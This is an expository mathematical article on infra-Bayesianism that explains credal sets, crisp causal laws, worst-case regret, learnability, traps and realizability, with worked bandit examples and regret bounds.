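# Regret and learnability for infra-Bayesian hypothesis classes built from credal sets

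## What does it mean to learn an environment, and why use sets of probabilities as hypotheses?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents that learn and act in a world too complex for them to describe in full. It extends reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that choose actions, observe the results and try to do better over time. In the ordinary Bayesian version, each of the agent's hypotheses is a complete probabilistic description of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such descriptions, and the agent judges its options by the worst case in the set.

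Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an AI alignment research programme. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023), the agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could hope to prove statements about how an AI system will behave over time in an unfamiliar environment. Kosoy and Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, published the first full account of infra-Bayesianism in 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the posts. They have since added a note directing newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence that began in 2025, because their own posts use obsolete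 notation. Gelb motivates the theory, summarises classical reinforcement learning, and then replaces single probability distributions with sets of them.

### The classical setting

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) starts with a bird that faces three levers. At each time step the bird steps on one lever, and a mechanism it cannot see releases seeds from a feeder with probability 0.9 for Lever 1, 0.5 for Lever 2 and 0.3 for Lever 3.

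The levers are the bird's actions, and "seeds" and "no seeds" are its observations. Gelb assumes finitely many of each. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and a destiny is an infinite one. An environment is a rule μ that gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each next observation o, given the history h and the agent's latest action a. In the bird's environment these probabilities depend only on the action, which makes it a bandit. In general the history can matter too. For example, a lever might release seeds only if the bird did not use it on the previous step.

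A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each history. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the bird tosses a fair coin to choose between Levers 1 and 2 on its first step. The history (Lever 1, no seeds) then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This policy is stochastic because it uses a coin. In a known environment, a stochastic policy cannot have a lower expected loss than the best deterministic policy, because it amounts to a random choice among deterministic policies and its expected loss is an average of theirs. Gelb shows this in the *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*. Policies here are therefore deterministic by default.

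The bird's preferences enter as a momentary loss L, equal to 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds. The total loss of a destiny is

L_γ = (1−γ) Σ γ^t L(o_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The time discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Without it, the losses over an infinite future could add up to infinity under every policy, and the bird couldn't compare policies. The weights γ^t sum to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ) keeps the total loss between 0 and 1. At every γ, the expected loss is 0.1 for a bird that always uses Lever 1 and 0.7 for one that always uses Lever 3.

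Gelb's general definition lets the momentary loss depend on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, not only on the latest observation, but not on anything outside that history. One reader of Gelb's post objected that this probably excludes most humans, because people still care about their children when blindfolded.

### Regret and learnability

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the same environment:

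Reg(π, μ, γ) = E[L_γ | π, μ] − min over π′ of E[L_γ | π′, μ].

Because later losses are discounted, two policies that agree for the first n steps can differ in expected loss by at most γ^n. Expected loss is therefore continuous in the policy, and it attains a minimum because the space of policies is compact. For the bird, always using Lever 3 has regret 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

A bird that knew the three probabilities would go straight to Lever 1 and have no regret. It has a learning problem if it knows only that the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 in some order, which gives a class of six possible environments. It could try each lever 100 times and then stay with the one that dropped seeds most often. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that it settles on a worse lever is below 1 in 2,000. The trial takes 300 steps, and how much these matter depends on γ, because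 the first n steps carry a share 1−γ^n of the total weight. At γ = 0.99 the trial takes up 95 percent of the weight, so the bird learns too late to benefit much. At γ = 0.9999 it takes up 3 percent. As γ approaches 1, the share taken up by any fixed period of exploration approaches zero.

The regret of this particular policy still does not tend to zero, because the small chance of settling on the wrong lever remains however patient the bird is. The remedy is to let the policy depend on γ. If the bird tries each lever about 1/√(1−γ) times, the chance of a wrong choice goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and so does the weight of the trial, which is at most about 3√(1−γ). Hence the classical definition: a class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, such that for every environment μ in the class

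Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Gelb calls this "non-anytime" learnability because the policy may change with γ. No policy in the family has to be optimal in any environment. Regret may also fall much more slowly in one environment than in another, because the definition sets no common rate. For bandits, the policy doesn't need to depend on γ. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, proves that classes of bandits are learnable with a policy that mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often.

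A Bayesian agent can learn a class of environments without searching for a learning family. It starts with a prior, a probability for each environment in the class, and picks the policy with the lowest average regret under that prior. If the class is countable and learnable, and the prior is non-dogmatic (every environment gets a positive probability), the policies chosen this way learn the class. This works because a learnable class has a learning family, whose average regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. If the Bayesian agent's regret in some environment with prior probability 0.01 kept returning to 0.2, its average regret would keep returning to at least 0.002. For some γ close to 1, the learning family would then have lower average regret than the agent, which contradicts the agent's choice of the policy with the lowest average regret.

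### Traps

The argument about the bird relies on early mistakes doing little harm. Gelb's example of the opposite case comes from Marcus Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence. In the environment HeavenHell, the agent can go left or right. Going left first puts it in heaven, where its loss is 0 at every step forever, and going right first puts it in hell, where its loss is 1 at every step forever. A second environment, HeavenHell Opp, swaps the two directions.

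No family of policies learns this pair. If a policy goes left first with probability p, its regret is 1−p in HeavenHell and p in HeavenHell Opp. The two regrets add up to 1 at every γ, so they cannot both tend to zero. Giving the future more weight does not help, because an agent that enters hell stays there. An agent with prior probability 0.4 on HeavenHell that goes left and finds itself in heaven can conclude with certainty which environment it is in, but only after it has made the one choice that matters.

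Hell is a trap, a situation that the agent can enter by mistake and that causes a permanent loss of performance. A class that contains a trap can still be learnable. The class containing only HeavenHell is learnable, because an agent that knows where the trap is goes left. A class can be unlearnable when an action needed to do well in one environment causes a permanent loss in another.

This seriously restricts the theory. Kosoy points out that the class of all computable environments contains pairs like this one, so no agent can have vanishing regret on the whole class. Other agents add to the problem because they remember what the agent has done to them. Matolcsi observes that the real world is full of traps, most notably death, and that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory explains well how to deal with them. Infra-Bayesianism addresses a different weakness of the classical theory.

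### Realizability

Everything so far concerns environments inside the agent's class. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of them. The matching condition for a Bayesian agent is that its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a positive probability, however small. Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that, under this condition, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of what it will see under the policy it follows. Without a grain of truth, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and an agent with low regret across its whole class can do badly in an environment outside that class.

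The assumption is hard to defend for an agent smaller than its world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The agent is also part of the physical world, and it cannot have a perfect model of itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the familiar argument that nobody can tell you what you are going to do, because you might listen to the prediction and do the opposite.

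A commenter on Gelb's post argued that an agent can learn a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function labels each graph with either the size of its largest clique (a set of points that are all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins among them). Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general. Yet a learner that can choose its own queries can tell which function it faces by asking about a graph of n points with every pair joined, since the answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. A reply in the same thread granted the point but called it mostly immaterial, because rescuing realizability would require a hypothesis class that is possible to write down in practice, feasible to learn, and rich enough to contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right, since the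 example refutes a general claim about complexity but doesn't make realizability any more plausible for the physical world.

A learner may lose its regret guarantee when its environment contains agents as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who both know the rules of their game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H and wants low regret against every strategy in H. A strategy that achieves this may have to be more complex than anything in H. If Bob uses such a strategy, it is outside the class Alice assumed, and her guarantee no longer applies. Enlarging H does not obviously help, because the strategy that learns the larger class may also lie outside it. Finding a natural, general class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, which Kosoy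 and Pathak consider still open. The best-known partial solution gives the players access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about agents who can consult the same device. Kosoy objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them together.

Such cases can arise in ordinary applications. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars whose style human drivers come to anticipate, and recommendation systems whose users adapt to them.

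Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which require no assumptions about the environment but ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some comparison class. This approach works well for many prediction problems, but Kosoy and Pathak report that it usually requires a prohibitive amount of data in reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but doesn't require a hypothesis to describe the environment completely.

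### From single distributions to credal sets

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every bit in an even position is 0, with no claim about the odd bits. The set of all probability distributions that make the even bits 0 with certainty expresses this hypothesis, which remains true however complex the odd bits are, even if they are uncomputable. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian could not simply average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. An agent that can only handle simple distributions would be certain that the odd bits follow a simple rule, and it may be wrong.

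The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. Knightian uncertainty differs from a probability held with little confidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that a person may decline to name a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

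For example, an observer is about to draw a ball from an urn of 100 balls, each red or black, and knows nothing about the proportions. A distribution over the two colours is determined by the probability p of red. Total ignorance corresponds to the set of all distributions, so p can be anywhere in [0, 1]. If the observer learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to [0, 1/4], but the observer still knows nothing about where p lies within that interval.

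Suppose the observer loses 1 if the ball is red. The expected loss is p, so the worst case is 1 under total ignorance and 1/4 after the news. If the observer instead loses 1 when the ball is black, the expected loss is 1−p, and the worst case is 1 in both cases. No single probability could produce these figures, because its chances of red and black must add up to 1.

Both intervals are credal sets, a term that Kosoy and Pathak trace to Levi. A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set contains its limit points. The open interval (0, 1) is not closed. If the loss is p, it can get arbitrarily close to 1 in this interval but never reach it, so no distribution in the set is the worst. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Suppose the observer learns that the urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75.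 Then p lies in [0, 1/4] ∪ [3/4, 1]. This set is closed but not convex, and so not a credal set, because an even mixture of p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 gives p = 1/2, which is not in it.

Adding the mixtures makes intuitive sense, because an observer who thinks two urns possible, and has no view on which is likelier, cannot rule out that somebody chose between them by tossing a coin. Adding them also never changes a worst-case expectation. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' expected losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Adding limit points doesn't change the worst case either. If the loss function is continuous, expected loss varies continuously with the distribution, so the expected loss at a limit point is the limit of the expected losses of the distributions approaching it, and cannot exceed their supremum. Gelb proves this continuity in the *Proof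 section to an introduction to credal sets*, and also proves that some member of every credal set attains the worst case. An agent that looks only at worst-case expectations will therefore make the same choices if we replace any nonempty set of distributions by its closed convex hull, the smallest closed and convex set containing it.

The closed convex hull of the union is all of [0, 1], so an observer who knows that the urn is lopsided ends up with the same set as one who knows nothing. For a single draw, this knowledge makes no difference to the worst case, because expected loss is linear in p and its maximum therefore lies at p = 0 or p = 1, both of which are in the union. The knowledge does matter for two draws from the same urn with replacement. The probability of red and then black is p(1−p), which is at most 3/16 for every urn in the union, and hence for every mixture of them, but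 is 1/4 for a half-red urn. The hull of distributions over pairs of draws therefore excludes the half-red urn and retains the observer's knowledge. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses sets of distributions over entire destinies, one set for each policy, so it can retain regularities like this that show up only over time.

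## How are worst-case loss, regret and learnability defined for these hypotheses?

In the classical theory, a policy and an environment together determine one probability distribution over destinies. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis starts from a set E of environments, so a policy π determines one distribution for each environment μ in the set, written μ^π. These distributions need not form a credal set, so the theory adds their mixtures and limit points. The result is a law, a function Λ that assigns a credal set to every policy:

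Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of {μ^π : μ in E}.

Gelb's full name for this function is "crisp causal law", and the original infra-Bayesianism posts call it a belief function. "Crisp" means its values are credal sets rather than the more general objects used elsewhere in the theory. If E contains only one environment, Λ(π) contains only one distribution, so every classical hypothesis is also a law.

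Gelb gives an example with two actions, a0 and a1, two observations, o0 and o1, and two environments, μ1 and μ2. After a0, the probability of o0 is 1/12 in μ1 and 1 in μ2. If a policy begins with a0, the first-step histories (a0, o0), (a0, o1), (a1, o0) and (a1, o1) have probabilities (1/12, 11/12, 0, 0) in μ1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) in μ2. The law assigns to this policy the line segment between these two points, which consists of all the distributions in which the first action is a0 and o0 has a probability between 1/12 and 1.

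### Worst-case loss and regret

The worst-case expected loss of a policy π under a law Λ is

E_Λ(π)[L_γ] = max over m in Λ(π) of E_m[L_γ].

Suppose that in Gelb's example o1 has a loss of 1 and o0 has a loss of 0. The worst-case loss on the first step is then 11/12, at the μ1 end of the segment. If the two losses are swapped, the worst-case loss is 1, at the μ2 end. Which environment is worst depends on the loss function and the policy.

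*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the worst case as an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and maximises the agent's expected lifetime loss. Murphy may therefore choose an environment in E that gives the agent low losses for a while, if this leads the agent to a wrong conclusion that causes larger losses later.

Regret under a law has the same form as classical regret, with worst-case losses in place of expected losses:

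Reg(π, Λ, L_γ) = E_Λ(π)[L_γ] − min over π′ of E_Λ(π′)[L_γ].

We can calculate a regret in Gelb's example if we assume that a1 yields each observation with probability 1/2 in both environments and that o1 is the bad outcome. For an agent that cares only about the first step (γ = 0), the worst-case loss is 11/12 for a0 and 1/2 for a1. The agent should therefore choose a1, and the regret of a0 is 11/12 − 1/2 = 5/12.

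An agent could instead minimize its largest classical regret across the environments. This rule gives a different answer, a0. The largest classical regret of a0 is 5/12, in μ1, while a1 has a classical regret of 1/2 in μ2, where a0 has zero loss. The two rules differ because classical regret compares the agent with one that knows the environment, while regret under a law compares it with one that knows only the law.

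The weaker benchmark makes it possible to learn an incomplete hypothesis. Under the law in Kosoy's example, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Suppose the agent guesses each bit and loses 1 for a wrong guess. For every deterministic policy, some sequence of bits makes every guess on the odd steps wrong. Those steps carry a share γ/(1+γ) of the total weight, which is close to 1/2 for a patient agent. A policy written for that sequence would lose nothing, so the agent's regret against it is at least γ/(1+γ). But γ/(1+γ) is also the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve under the law. A policy that always guesses 0 on the even steps achieves it, and so has no regret against the weaker benchmark.

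Appel and Kosoy use the same benchmark, in terms of rewards over a fixed number of rounds. They reject comparison with the best action in hindsight, which they note is usually the benchmark in adversarial reinforcement learning, because of an earlier impossibility result. It shows that regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length in some decision problems where nature chooses the distribution of each state change from a set.

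The bit-guessing example also shows why it matters that policies are deterministic. Tossing a coin gains an agent nothing in a known environment, but it can gain a great deal under a law. If the agent tosses a fair coin for each odd guess and nature cannot foresee the result, it expects to get half of those guesses right whatever the bits are, which halves its worst-case loss. Gelb keeps policies deterministic and puts the coin into the environment, so the agent acts by using a randomising device and observes its output. The hypothesis then has to specify how far the agent can trust the device. The coin helps if every environment in E makes the tosses fair and independent of the bits, but it may not if some environments can rig them. Allowing stochastic policies instead would assume that every agent has a source of randomness that its environment cannot influence.

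### Why a best policy exists

The definition of regret subtracts a minimum over infinitely many policies, so it makes sense only if some policy attains that minimum. By the classical bound, if two policies agree for the first n steps, their losses differ by at most γ^n in every environment. Their worst-case losses therefore also differ by at most γ^n, even if E is infinite.

Take a sequence of policies whose worst-case losses approach the infimum. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many ways to play the first step, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one of them. Among these, infinitely many also agree on the second step, and so on. The shared instructions define a limit policy. For every n, policies arbitrarily far along the sequence agree with it for n steps, so its worst-case loss exceeds the infimum by at most γ^n. Since γ^n tends to 0 as n grows,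 the limit policy attains the infimum.

Gelb proves this in a more general form, for any continuous loss function. The argument is that the space of policies is compact and a law is a continuous function of the policy, so worst-case loss is continuous too. Continuity depends on how closeness between distributions is measured, and Gelb's exposition and proofs do not match on this. The exposition uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under that measure, laws are not continuous. For example, one policy might always choose a0, while another chooses a0 for n steps and a1 from then on. The event "a1 occurs at some point" has probability 0 under the first policy and 1 under the second, so the total variation distance is 1 for every n, even though the two policies become indistinguishable for a discounting agent as n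 grows.

The proofs use the weak topology, which the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance induces. This distance compares the expectations of functions whose values on two destinies differ by at most γ^n when the destinies first differ at step n. The two policies above therefore produce distributions at most γ^n apart, and laws are continuous.

The choice also affects which sets count as closed. Suppose a bird knows that its feeder will release seeds exactly once, but not when. If the seeds come at step n, the total loss is 1 − (1−γ)γ^n, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. The set of all distributions over the step at which the seeds arrive is convex and closed in total variation, but no member has the largest expected loss. Closing the set in the weak topology adds the destiny in which the seeds never come, where the loss is exactly 1. The results in Gelb's proofs hold provided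 that "closed" in the definition of a credal set over destinies means closed in the weak topology.

### Learnability

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, such that for every law Λ in the class

Reg(π_γ, Λ, L_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because a single family has to work for all the laws, and the agent does not know in advance which of them hold. If each law could have its own family, every class would be learnable, since the best policy for a law has no regret under it.

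Gelb's two environments, with the added assumption about a1 and the same probabilities at every step, form a simple class. Let Λ1 be the law that contains only μ1, and Λ2 the law that contains only μ2. The agent can follow the policy of choosing a0 until it first sees o1, and a1 from then on. Under Λ2 it never sees o1 and has zero regret. Under Λ1 it soon switches to a1, the better action there, and its regret is 5(1−γ)/(12−γ). This regret is 5/12 at γ = 0 and less than 0.005 at γ = 0.99. It tends to zero as γ tends to 1, so the policy learns the class.

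The result is different if the agent has a single hypothesis, the law Λ generated from both environments. No policy can guarantee a loss below 1/2 under Λ, because no policy does better than that in μ1. An agent that always chooses a1 loses exactly 1/2, so it has no regret under Λ and no reason to try a0. In μ2, it gives up half of its possible reward forever. The choice of hypothesis class therefore determines what the agent has to learn. To achieve low regret, the agent must respond to differences between laws, but it can ignore differences between environments within a law if they don't affect the worst case.

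As in the classical case, regret may fall faster under one hypothesis than under another, and the differences can be unlimited. Suppose Lever 1 releases seeds half the time, while Lever 2 releases nothing the first k times a bird uses it and seeds every time after that. The class contains one such environment for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, and one in which Lever 2 never works. The same trial length works here as for the three levers. The bird tries Lever 2 about 1/√(1−γ) times at the start and gives up if no seeds appear. For any particular k, this trial is long enough once γ is close enough to 1.

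At γ = 0.9999, however, the bird gives up after 100 tries. If k is 1,000, its loss is about 0.50, while a bird that knew k would have a loss of about 0.10. There are environments like this at every γ, so the largest regret over the class does not tend to zero. No other family of policies avoids this. To do well when Lever 2 never works, the bird has to abandon it after a small part of its life, and in some environment the lever starts working soon afterwards.

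### Optimal policies under a prior

An agent with a prior ζ over a countable class of laws can average its regrets. The infra-Bayes regret of a policy is

IBReg(π, ζ, L_γ) = Σ ζ(Λ_i) Reg(π, Λ_i, L_γ), summed over the laws Λ_i in the class.

A policy is infra-Bayes optimal if it minimises this average. The subtracted minima do not depend on π, so the same policy also minimises the average worst-case loss. An optimal policy always exists, because the γ^n bound also holds for the average and the argument for a single law applies again. A law under which every policy has the same worst-case loss contributes no regret, so it does not affect the agent's choice. For example, the agent ignores the hypothesis that it is doomed whatever it does, even if that hypothesis is very probable.

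The classical theorem about non-dogmatic priors carries over to laws: infra-Bayes optimal policies learn any countable class that is learnable. Let π*_γ be the optimal policies and π_γ a family that learns the class. For every law Λ_j,

ζ(Λ_j) · Reg(π*_γ, Λ_j, L_γ) ≤ IBReg(π*_γ, ζ, L_γ) ≤ IBReg(π_γ, ζ, L_γ) → 0.

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of a sum of nonnegative terms. The second holds because π*_γ minimises the average. We still need to show that the learning family's average regret goes to zero. For any ε > 0, there are finitely many laws whose total prior probability is at least 1 − ε/2. For γ close enough to 1, the learning family's regret is below ε/2 under each of these laws. The remaining laws add at most ε/2, because regret never exceeds 1, so the average is below ε. Dividing the chain of inequalities by ζ(Λ_j) gives the theorem.

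The division requires ζ(Λ_j) to be positive, which the non-dogmatic prior guarantees. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* notes that in the classical case, a policy can be optimal and still do arbitrarily badly in an environment of prior probability zero. The class must be countable because no prior can give positive probability to each of uncountably many laws. Countability also lets the proof split the class into finitely many laws and a remainder of small probability. Gelb's own proofs, in *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, are longer and exchange a limit with an infinite sum, which assumes that the optimal policies' regret in each environment has a limit. The chain of inequalities does not need this assumption.

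The same reasoning bounds the regret at each fixed γ. If the average regret is 0.001, the regret under a law with prior probability 0.1 is at most 0.01. For a law with prior probability 0.001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that finding an optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, so results about every policy with low regret are more useful than results about the optimal one.

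### The dispute over priors on laws

The definition of infra-Bayes regret has three layers: each distribution expresses ordinary chance, each law expresses Knightian uncertainty over distributions, and the prior assigns probabilities to the laws. A reader of Gelb's sequence saw the reason for the first two layers but found the definition odd, and asked why an agent that refuses to assign probabilities inside a law should assign them to laws.

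The two kinds of uncertainty lead to different choices. If the earlier agent that cares only about the first step gives Λ2 prior probability w, its average loss is (1−w) · 11/12 for a0 and 1/2 for a1, so it chooses a0 if w is greater than 5/11. With the single law Λ, it chooses a1 whatever it might think about the odds. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that can use both kinds of uncertainty. Its classical mixtures combine hypotheses with weights, while its Knightian mixtures pool them without weights and take the worst case. Either kind of mixture can contain the other.

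Kosoy replied that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning theory, and that nobody has to use the average. Kosoy's papers with coauthors, including work with Appel, prove uniform bounds, which hold for every hypothesis in a class at once and need no prior. Kosoy added that infra-Bayes regret has a natural meaning as the gap between the agent's performance and that of an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

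The reader then asked when a probability distribution over laws could be justified, given that the truth usually lies outside a hypothesis space made of laws. Kosoy answered that the class probably still contains a coarsening of the truth, meaning a law that holds in the true environment but leaves out detail. One could start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours the simpler ones. Even these would be too complex for the agent to compute with, so one would replace each description with a manageable law that coarsens it and carry the probabilities over to the laws.

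Kosoy also suggested reading the prior as a way to require low regret under most laws, rather than as a belief. It gives less weight to complex laws, which an agent should expect to learn more slowly. Uniform bounds are typically possible only if something limits the complexity of the hypotheses. For example, the largest regret over the class for the bird with the delayed lever never vanishes, so a bird that minimised only the largest regret might do poorly even in the easy environments. Under any non-dogmatic prior, however, the optimal policies learn the class.

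Another reader expected the theory to use a credal set of priors and to minimise the largest average regret over that set. Kosoy had already mentioned this option in her first reply, under the name "infraprior". It gives infra-Bayes regret if the set contains a single prior, and the largest regret under any law if the set contains every prior.

A prior over laws reduces to a single law, which also weakens the objection to the three layers. The new law is generated by all the mixtures formed by choosing one environment from each original law and weighting them by the prior. A policy's worst-case loss under this combined law equals the prior-weighted average of its worst-case losses under the original laws, because the worst environment in each law can be chosen separately. An infra-Bayes optimal policy is therefore a best policy for the combined law. Its regret under that law is zero, but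 its infra-Bayes regret is usually positive, because infra-Bayes regret compares it with an agent that knows which of the original laws is true. Kosoy has made the related point that an agent's performance under a prior does not depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses, whereas its regret does.

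## Which classes are learnable, and how fast can regret fall?

HeavenHell and HeavenHell Opp, the two environments with heaven and hell swapped, are also laws, and the class containing both is unlearnable for the same reason as before. Suppose the class instead contains only the single law generated by both environments. Whichever way the agent goes first, one of the environments sends it to hell, so every deterministic policy has a worst-case loss of 1. They all therefore have zero regret, and the class is trivially learnable. The agent is no safer than before, because its regret is zero only because the best policy for this law is as bad as any other.

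Merging laws never makes a class harder to learn. Suppose a policy has regret at most ε under each of two laws. Its worst-case loss under the merged law is the larger of its worst-case losses under the two. The benchmark for regret is the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve, and it is at least as large under the merged law as under either law alone. The policy's regret under the merged law is therefore also at most ε. But a vaguer law makes the benchmark easier to meet, so low regret guarantees less. The interesting classes have laws precise enough to be worth learning and mistakes that the agent can recover from.

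### A bandit with two laws

In a robust bandit, each action has a fixed credal set of outcomes, and nature picks a distribution from it each round. Nature may take the whole history into account. Suppose that there are two actions, a and b, that each round costs the agent either 0 or 1, and that the probability of a cost of 1 lies in these ranges:

| Law | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Λ1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
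| Λ2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Under Λ1 the best policy is to always play a, which has a worst-case loss of 0.5. Under Λ2 the best policy is to always play b, again with a worst-case loss of 0.5. An agent that always plays a has no regret under Λ1, but its worst-case loss under Λ2 is 0.6, so its regret there is 0.1 at every γ.

Trying both actions and then committing to one also fails. Under Λ1, nature can set the probability of a loss to 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b during the trial. If the agent then commits to b, nature raises b's probability to 0.6, and the regret tends to 0.1 as the trial's share of the total weight shrinks. Committing to a is no safer, because nature could produce the same trial under Λ2 and then raise a's probability to 0.6. More data from the trial would not help, because both laws allow the trial probabilities.

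The agent can succeed if it keeps checking. It starts with b and switches permanently to a if b's average loss over the first n rounds ever exceeds 0.5 + m_n, where

m_n = √( ln(n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) ) and δ = 1−γ.

The margin m_n allows for bad luck and shrinks as n grows.

Under Λ2, the probability of a loss from b is at most 0.5 in every round. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each round's probabilities to depend on earlier results, the probability that b's average loss exceeds 0.5 + m_n after n rounds is at most exp(−2n·m_n²) = δ/(n(n+1)). These bounds sum to δ over all n, so the probability that the agent ever switches is at most 1−γ. Its expected loss in any round is at most 0.5 before a switch and 0.6 after one, so its regret is at most 0.1(1−γ).

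Now suppose Λ1 holds. While the agent plays b, its total loss after n rounds exceeds 0.5n by at most n·m_n, since otherwise it would have switched. The round that triggers the switch adds at most 0.5 to this excess. After the switch the agent plays a, whose expected loss is at most 0.5 per round. The expected excess over the first T rounds is therefore at most T·m_T + 0.5, which grows roughly like √T.

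We can convert this into a discounted loss by supposing that the agent stops after each round with probability 1−γ. It reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the discounted loss L_γ is (1−γ) times the expected total loss before it stops. The agent lasts 1/(1−γ) rounds on average, and the bound on the excess is a concave function of T, so we can substitute this average for T. The regret under Λ1 is then at most on the order of √((1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))). The exact bound is 0.037 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.005 at γ = 0.999999. The bound tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the policy learns the class.

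Nature gains nothing by deceiving the agent here. If nature holds b at 0.3 for 1,000 rounds and then raises it to 0.6, b's average takes about 2,000 more rounds to reach 0.5. Over those 3,000 rounds, the agent loses no more than Λ1 allows. The agent may never find out which law holds. If nature keeps b at 0.4 forever, the agent probably plays b forever and does better than the benchmark under either law.

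### General results

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that every class of robust bandits with finitely many actions is learnable, and proves it for countable classes. The policy that learns classical bandits also works here. It mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far. Apart from chance, the average loss of the best action under the true law cannot stay above that action's worst-case expected loss. If another action's average loss rises above this level, the policy switches to the best action, so nature cannot keep the agent's loss above this level for long.

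The proof only has to cover finite classes, because a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. To see why, list the laws as Λ1, Λ2, Λ3, … For each n, some family of policies learns the first n laws, so its regret under all of them is below 1/n once γ is at least some γ_n. We can choose these thresholds so that they increase towards 1. When γ is between γ_n and γ_(n+1), the agent uses the policy for that γ from the family that learns the first n laws. Its regret under any law Λ_j is below 1/n whenever n ≥ j, so it tends to zero as γ tends to 1. The argument is the same for environments and for laws.

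A broader result allows actions to have lasting effects. In an infra-POMDP (short for infra-Bayesian partially observed Markov decision process), the world has a hidden state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on it. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set, from which nature chooses the distribution over next states. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever nature does. This rules out traps such as hell. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable, but gives no proof and credits the result to Kosoy.

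### Regret over a fixed number of rounds

Learnability requires regret to vanish but does not say how quickly. Papers on rates usually replace the discount with a fixed number of rounds T, and use a reward r instead of a loss. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. Let V_M be the largest worst-case expected reward per round that any single action guarantees under M. Appel and Kosoy define regret as

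Reg(π, M, T) = max over θ of ( T·V_M − E[r_1 + … + r_T] ),

where θ ranges over all environments consistent with M, meaning that in every round, after any history, the distribution of outcomes lies in M(a).

This is regret under a law, in different notation. The term T·V_M does not depend on θ, so the maximum occurs in the environment with the lowest expected reward. T·V_M is the highest total expected reward that any policy can guarantee. Repeating the best action guarantees it, and no policy can guarantee more, because every outcome may be drawn from the worst distribution in the chosen action's credal set. If reward is 1 minus loss, regret is the policy's worst-case total loss minus the smallest worst-case total loss that any policy can achieve.

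Total regret normally grows with T, so the counterpart of vanishing discounted regret is total regret that grows more slowly than T. If a policy has regret at most c√T for every T, where c is a constant, then its discounted regret is at most c√(1−γ), by the same stopping argument as before. Many algorithms need to know T in advance, but Appel and Kosoy note that restarting such an algorithm with twice the horizon each time (the "doubling trick") removes this requirement without changing the rate much.

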